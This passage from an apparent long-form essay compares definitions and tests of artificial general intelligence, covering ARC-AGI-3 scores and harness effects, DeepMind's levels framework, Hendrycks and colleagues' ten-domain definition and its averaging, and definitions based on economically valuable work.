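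The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how machines improved on the earlier tests. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. Scores rose when systems began to adapt while working on a puzzle. Test-time training, which keeps adjusting a model's weights as it works on a puzzle, reached 53.5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models improved by reasoning at length before they answered. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

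The foundation suspects that preparation explains part of this. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it used grids of digits and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", which matches ARC's colour code. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones. This raises the model's test score but may not raise its intelligence as defined by Chollet's formula.

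### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In one game, tu93, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy so that the player can work out the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

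The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the machine's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring heavily penalizes aimless exploration.

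Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A machine that finishes the first three levels in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

The foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Some untrained people can therefore solve each game, but the typical tester did not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's own records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a gap of this kind is to be expected when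 the baseline comes only from people who completed the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the foundation's April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto listed the next scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He remarked that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one set of conditions under which this happened sooner.

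| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

These scores come from the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps off the internet and uses to test companies' models. It reserves another 55 for its own competition.

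### Why Astra has two scores

Astra played the same games with both harnesses, which differed in how much information they kept from one action to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

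Suppose that on its twelfth action a model works out that a gate opens only from the left, but writes down only its next move. With the standard harness, on its thirteenth action the model can see that move but not the reason for it. It may then test the gate again, which uses another action. With the adapter, the model can still see its earlier conclusion.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

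Memory made an even bigger difference for Astra, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level, including "none". The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of the six adapter results.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep the strategy it has found itself. Researchers at Duke University had built a different kind of harness after studying a few of the public games. It supplied a strategy that suited some games, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant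 of one game but leaving it at 0% on another.

Chollet makes a similar distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results with such settings alongside the standard results, although it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human testers could remember their reasoning between moves.

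There is also a dispute about what the low early scores measured. The foundation took the Duke result as evidence that models could read the grids well enough but lacked the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, from November 2026, argues that perception matters more than planning. If so, part of the early gap between models and people came from the difficulty of seeing a picture in 4,096 numbers, which has little to do with learning.

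### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games. In April, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra has effectively reached human parity on the test.

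The foundation still does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that range of skills. Its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. People can also learn to run a restaurant kitchen, where suppliers fail to turn up, customers change their minds and there is no clear signal of success.

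ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, though its position could look like a change of standard after a defeat. The position is also logically sound. If AGI means being able to learn anything a person can, a system that fails one fair test is not AGI, but a system that passes might still fail another. The drawback is that a series of such tests can keep ruling systems out or leave the question open without ever establishing that a system is AGI. The foundation's next tests may cover self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

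High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect training on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public, so it could have trained the model this way. The Decoder compared Opus 5's result with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game. Witness is one person's benchmark, and the comparison doesn't cover Astra, but Astra came out even later than Opus 5, so it could have been trained on similar games too. The foundation tries to limit the problem by giving its hidden games different mechanics from the public ones.

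Astra's 62.7% run also cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula does not include computing costs, though he noted that other versions of the measure could.

### Learning that lasts

Most critics who say that current systems cannot learn mean learning that lasts longer than a game. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so whatever the model picks up from a user exists only in its context, the text it can read at that moment, and disappears with it. Oriol Vinyals makes a version of this complaint in a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, where he says that models still can't learn from experience. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that scaling up a model lets it cover more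 tasks but produces only "broader narrow intelligence", because the system's structure stays fixed and still depends on choices that people made.

The usual reply is that a system doesn't need to change its weights if it can keep notes. OpenAI's July experiment supports this within a single game, since Sol learned much better once it could keep its earlier conclusions. Astra went further when ARC Prize tried it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In the maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the results. A later session could in principle start with those programs.

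If a bookkeeping system learns that one supplier always puts the tax in the wrong column, it can keep that lesson for years as a one-line note. Notes work less well for skills that people can't put into words. An experienced nurse may recognise which patient is about to get worse without being able to say how. To match her, a system might have to store hundreds of cases and find the right ones each time, or retrain its weights.

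The ARC results can't settle this disagreement, since they cover single games rather than months of work. Chollet's formalism doesn't cover long-term learning either, because for simplicity it starts the learner afresh on each task, though he says it could be extended to lifelong learning. A better test would give a system fifty related jobs over six months and count how many examples it needed for each. If the count fell as it does for a human trainee, and the system could still do the first job at the end, it would hardly matter whether the learning was stored in its weights or in a folder. It would still matter under a definition that covers only the model, because the folder is part of the harness.

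### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation but sets a more demanding standard. He calls a system AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" can set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments. It needs its own motives and an understanding of cause and effect, and it has to judge when to gather more knowledge and when to act on what it has. For example, to find out why a crop is failing, it would have to choose which explanations to test, leave some plots untreated for comparison, and stop once the evidence was good enough.

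Bennett measures adaptability by which tasks a system can complete, how quickly it adapts and how much energy it uses. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This rule can't rank most real systems. For example, Astra can do mathematics that most biologists can't, but it can't do their fieldwork. Ranking them would again depend on how much weight each task receives.

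Bennett's criticism of Chollet is more useful. He argues that whether a system succeeds depends on the software, the body or machine that runs it, and the environment in which the result is judged, so it makes no sense to call the software alone intelligent. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this well.

Bennett also wrote in 2025 that models built mainly by scaling up, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty, because by definition there are few examples of anything new. The results of 2026 make that claim hard to maintain for language models as a whole, though he already regarded o3 as a hybrid of two methods rather than a product of scale alone. Astra experiments in a modest way when it plays an unfamiliar game, by forming a rule, testing it and revising it. But the game's designers have guaranteed that there is something to find and that a few hundred actions are enough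 to find it. Scientists have no such guarantee, and they also have to choose the question.

### What current systems have shown

Chollet's own measure cannot show whether current systems are AGI, because it has no pass mark and nobody can calculate it. To meet ARC Prize's definition, a system of late 2026 would have to learn every human skill, including physical ones, as efficiently as people do. Astra has matched human learning efficiency only on one family of games. To meet Bennett's definition, a system would also have to choose and run its own investigations.

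Even for the games, outsiders can't tell whether Astra learned quickly or was prepared by its training unless OpenAI publishes how many similar games Astra trained on.

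## Definitions that compare a system with human abilities

Under a performance-based definition, only what a system can already do matters, not how it learned to do it. Astra's skill at games would count in full even if Astra had needed a million practice games to acquire it. The standard is human ability, so whether a system qualifies depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. "Humans" could mean a typical person, in which case the system would have to understand a lease and plan a holiday, but not prove theorems in topology. It could also mean humanity as a whole, in which case the system would have to match whoever is best at each task. A few people invented AlphaFold, so only the second reading includes that feat. Shane Legg's older definition is closer to the first reading.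 *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can *typically* do, but finds it unclear which tasks and which people he had in mind.

### A grid in place of a finish line

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, replaced the single threshold with a grid modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it does at that level.

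| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
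| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A later version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, renames the fourth level "Exceptional". A system in the bottom-right cell would be a superintelligence.

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the skill in question. A program that translates Hungarian contracts badly would still do better than most people, because most people know no Hungarian. But its level would depend on how it compares with Hungarian translators, and it might do worse than nearly all of them.

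A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. A system that does 100 kinds of task at least as well as the median skilled adult, and 40 of them better than 95% of skilled adults, is Competent rather than Expert. The tasks are all non-physical and include what the team calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

### AlphaFold and the chatbots of 2023

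Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. They classify it as narrow because it does nothing else.

The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level, but they were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. The team therefore ranked them as "Emerging AGI", four levels below AlphaFold in performance but in the general column rather than the narrow one.

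The label "Emerging AGI" can mislead because it applies the term "AGI" to systems that most definitions exclude. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 argument that language models were already AGI fits the Emerging level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could therefore agree on how to classify a system within this framework.

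AlphaFold's place in the grid depends on what it does, not on how hard it was to invent. Inventing a comparable tool would be evidence that a general system had great skill at one kind of research, but the system's level would still depend on how it did on most other tasks.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where the AI acts on its own. In grades 1 to 4, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, respectively. More capable systems make the higher grades possible, but people can still choose a lower one, for instance in a school or where a mistake would be dangerous. The team gives scientific discovery, such as "protein-folding", as an example of grade 4, where the AI leads and a person guides it. That grade seems too high for AlphaFold, which predicts a structure only after somebody has given it a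 sequence.

The team grades autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's charter makes "highly autonomous" part of the definition of AGI. The team also ignores deployment when assigning levels, so a system that can do a lawyer's work keeps its level even if the law forbids anyone to use it for that.

### How many tasks are enough

The grid does not come with a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say that drawing one up is very complex and needs people from many institutions and disciplines. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do.

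They are also unclear about what counts as passing. A system earns a level by reaching it on "most" tasks, but in a footnote they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. They add that testers can rule a system out by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that does 95 of 100 tasks well enough would seem to meet the first standard, but testers could still rule it out for the five it fails. Real systems are likely to be uneven enough for this to matter.

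Others have criticised the generality axis for having only two values. A system that handles all of medicine and nothing else is neither clearly narrow, like one for protein folding, nor clearly broad, like one for general office work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose finer degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, there are five degrees, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

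Aguilera Briones notes that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain linked to DeepMind, whose models are among the candidates.

### DeepMind's plan for measurement

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Morris and Legg co-wrote. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

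Burnell and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. First, testers give a system many tasks for each of ten faculties. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues want each one to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

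The comparison group is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than skilled adults. This makes sense for a faculty everyone has, such as attention, but works less well for specialist knowledge, which the plan counts under memory. If fewer than 1% of the sample are lawyers, a system could beat 99% of the sample on legal knowledge and still score lower than every lawyer in it.

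Burnell and colleagues think a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the team would still want further checks, because no sample contains everything that humans can do. This caution matters for the wider reading of Hassabis's definition, because the few people who could have designed AlphaFold are very unlikely to be in a representative sample.

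Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. This is a problem for tests such as a history quiz, which measures searching more than memory if the system can search the internet. They say the human participants should at least have the same tools.

The plan has not yet produced a judgment about any real system. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and the team says that existing benchmarks have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

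### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give scores. Its many co-authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus, who rarely agree about how close AGI is. The paper defines an AGI as a system with at least the breadth and depth of mental skill of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a test using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The AGI test covers ten domains derived from the theory, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

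| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
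| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

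The definition specifies at length what a system must be able to do, and the sample tasks only illustrate the domains. A high score on an existing dataset usually counts as necessary but not sufficient. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available at the time, which makes the definition harder to game than a fixed exam because developers can't train on questions that nobody has written yet. The drawback, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

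Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. It also scored zero on smaller tests in other domains, including inferring a hidden sorting rule, holding sounds in working memory, reasoning about shapes, judging music, and avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In the speed domain, it earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none on the other seven tests. Tests on which it scored zero account for 30 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, and it lost the other 13 on tests where it earned partial credit.

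Hendrycks and colleagues regard the gap in models' memory as perhaps their most important limitation. They object to "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model with a very long context can reread a whole project every morning, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when the work takes weeks. They also see internet search as a cover for unreliable recall. Under DeepMind's plan, by contrast, built-in tools are part of the system. If a product uses saved notes to summarise yesterday's story correctly, it should get the points under a definition based on capabilities.

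### The averaging problem

Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, drops even more when a score is low. In the next table, nine domains score 100% and only the tenth varies.

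| Tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The arithmetic mean is barely higher for a system with half a normal memory than for one with amnesia. The geometric mean is noticeably higher, but most of the increase comes from the first percentage point of the memory score, which could be a single lucky answer.

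A published proposal to change the averaging came within weeks. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a strength in one domain shouldn't cancel out a failure in another. He uses a formula that includes all three means:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates the score for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58%, the total he used, to 24%. The imaginary system with nine perfect domains would score just under 40%.

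Fourati's argument that a general system needs all of the abilities is persuasive, but the 24% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how he handles scores of zero. A single zero would make the mean zero throughout the strict half of the range, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with this floor, but the same ability scores would give about 39% with a floor of one hundredth and zero with no floor.

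The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Storing memories and retrieving them are separate domains in this scheme. If they formed a single domain, GPT-5 would score 20% in it, no domain would be at zero, and the geometric mean of the nine domains would be about 54%.

Fourati supports his measure with results from ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on it, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to 58%. But the puzzles test one kind of reasoning, so there is little reason to expect scores on them to equal an average over ten domains. Claude Opus 5 has since solved most of the same puzzles, which does not show that its long-term memory has improved.

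Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded in their paper that the total score could mislead, giving the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which is a better solution than any of the averages. The choice of average also doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI. They reserve that name for a score of 100%, and since no domain can score above 100%, each of these means gives 100% only if every domain does. The dispute is about how far GPT-5 was from AGI, but its 57% score doesn't measure distance in any usual sense, because the missing 43 points could require one breakthrough or ten.

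### Tests made for people

A test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of fifteen digits takes an impressive working memory for a person, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it repeats them. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether traditional psychometric tests suit computers before using them.

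Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, raises the more basic difficulty that counting abilities doesn't measure what psychologists call "general intelligence", which is the correlation between abilities. In people, a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in a set of test results, so a person's scores on a few tests help predict the rest. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models, treating the models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared.

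If this decline is real, a machine's success in ten domains is becoming a weaker guide to how it will do in an eleventh. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, and 64% is still above the usual human range. Correlations between models can also arise because newer models are better at almost everything, or because they share training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach mainly by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. (Someone who agrees with LeCun that human ability isn't general will reject that premise.) They also argue that testing narrow abilities one at a time makes it harder for a system to hide a weakness behind a strength, and they advise testers to reword questions in case the model has seen them before. They admit that their examples are specific to English and don't suit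 every culture.

It is also uncertain how real adults would score. One sample question asks for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. Many people with good degrees would therefore not meet this definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues cite this framework among existing efforts and complain that such efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

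### Weights and invention

Equal weights are simple, but they make speed count as much as reasoning. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as inferring a hidden rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, so perfecting it in a later model would add only three points.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and that this is one of many possible configurations. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference for GPT-5. Moving speed's 10% weight to reasoning would raise the total from 57% to 61%, and moving it to memory storage would lower the total to 54%. The weights would matter more for a system close to perfect in most domains, because its total would depend almost entirely on how much its few weak domains counted.

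None of the ten domains tests whether a system can invent something. The closest tasks are listing uses for a pencil and proposing several solutions to a practical problem. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a commentary that predates the models of autumn 2026, Todd lists novel research among the especially important cognitive skills at which models were still weaker than human experts. A model could score 100% on the ten domains without being able to do novel research.

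The omission is deliberate, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. Few well-educated adults could have invented AlphaFold. The authors use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better AI systems, and they say that strategically important types of AI like this could arrive before or after AGI. Under their definition, then, being AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to invent an AlphaFold.

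DeepMind's researchers leave more room for invention but have no test for it either. Morris and colleagues wanted a future benchmark to include creativity and open-ended tasks. Burnell and colleagues later decided against making creativity a separate faculty, because judging whether something new is also good is subjective and varies from field to field. They would test components of creativity, such as the ability to produce many different ideas. Producing ideas is easier than finding out which of them work. Laboratories can check the predictions of a tool like AlphaFold against real proteins, so the tool would be easier to judge than the creativity of its inventor.

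### Verdicts on current systems

GPT-5 was not AGI by the ten-domain definition. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of late 2026 have no official score. If one of them still had no long-term memory storage by the definition's standards, it could score at most 90%.

The last published ranking on DeepMind's grid is also old, and may well be out of date. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging AGI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems of about 2024 rank no higher on the same scheme. Morris and colleagues gave mathematics and factual accuracy as their two examples of tasks on which chatbots were still at the Emerging level. By 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain test, though still none for avoiding hallucinations. To count as Competent AGI, a model of late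 2026 would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and nobody can check that until someone decides which tasks to count.

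## Definitions based on economically valuable work

A test of general ability needs a list of tasks, and the labour market provides one. Employers decide which tasks are worth paying for, and wages give each task a rough weight. OpenAI used this idea in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test rests on the same idea. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his statement that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". Nilsson's lecture slides present the test alongside Turing's and list sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A program without a body could attempt to work as a financial examiner but not as a housekeeping cleaner.

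MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the employment test even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. That seems right, since a degree prepares a student for only a few of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

Nilsson's test requires only acceptable work, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform humans, though only at "most" work rather than all of it.

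### The wording of the charter

It is hard to say when a system is "highly autonomous", because the charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. Three language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. Human researchers directed the models, checked the facts and revised the text. The models did a large part of a job that think tanks pay people to do, but not on their own. The case would be less clear if the researchers had only approved the final draft. Sarma and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving autonomy out of their own definition, which is otherwise close to the charter's but also counts work that is only as good as a human's.

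"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a program translates contracts slightly worse than a professional but costs a hundredth as much. Many customers would switch to it. The program outperforms the translator if cost counts, but not if only quality does.

Because the definition uses the plural "systems", a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together meet it by outperforming humans at most work, even if none of them were general. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft avoided this problem by using the singular, "a highly autonomous system".

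OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without reference to work or autonomy.

### An economy of ten jobs

The word "most" is ambiguous too, because there are several ways to measure an amount of work. Imagine an economy of 100 people who all work the same hours. Each of its ten jobs consists of ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay. The last column shows how many of the ten tasks a machine does better than the people who do them now.

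| Job | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | $60 | 10 |
| Accountant | 5 | $60 | 10 |
| Translator | 5 | $40 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 5 | $100 | 8 |
| Receptionist | 5 | $20 | 8 |
| Manager | 10 | $60 | 7 |
| Teacher | 10 | $30 | 5 |
| Nurse | 10 | $30 | 2 |
| Builder | 20 | $20 | 0 |
| Cleaner | 20 | $15 | 0 |

The machine's share of the work depends on the unit:

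- *Tasks.* It does 60 of the 100 tasks better, or 60%.
- *Jobs.* It does every task better in only three of the ten jobs, or 30%.
- *Hours.* The tasks it does better take up 42% of all working hours, because the two largest jobs are ones it can't do at all.
- *Wages.* Those tasks earn $2,210 of the $3,600 that the economy pays per hour, or 61%, because the machine is best at well-paid work.

The machine therefore counts as AGI if we measure by tasks or wages, but not if we measure by jobs or hours. Other choices matter just as much. If a job counts once the machine is better at more than half of its tasks, the share of jobs rises from 30% to 60%. Leaving out physical work, as METR's definition does, removes the builders and cleaners and raises the share of hours from 42% to 70%.

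None of these measures gives much weight to rare achievements. The people who invented AlphaFold accounted for a tiny fraction of the world's working hours and wages, so a system could meet the charter's definition by any of the four measures without being able to do what they did.

### Work that changes as machines take it over

Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the set of paid tasks grows, but it can also shrink, because people stop doing a job for pay once a machine does it more cheaply. Suppose the programmers, accountants and translators in the imaginary economy lose their jobs and all 20 become carers, whose work the machine can't do. The share of people's remaining work hours that the machine could cover falls from 42% to 22%, although the machine has not lost any ability. The simplest solution is to keep using the list of paid tasks from a particular year.

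The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* argues that a vague boundary matters less for a product than for a scientific concept. It responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released. In her view, scientists now do better by studying separate capabilities. The post largely accepts her point about science but notes that "word processor" is not a scientific concept either, and everyone knows what it means. Word processors changed office work enormously without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. AGI could similarly be a product that covers so many intellectual tasks that employers stop hiring people to do them.

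This is a good defence of the concept, though it doesn't set a threshold for AGI. People rarely need to know exactly when a program became a word processor, but OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know when AGI had arrived because their contract attached legal consequences to it.

### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge chooses the job, which avoids the need to list all the world's jobs. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of remote work and doesn't reveal the job in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback as it works. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as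 a skilled human.

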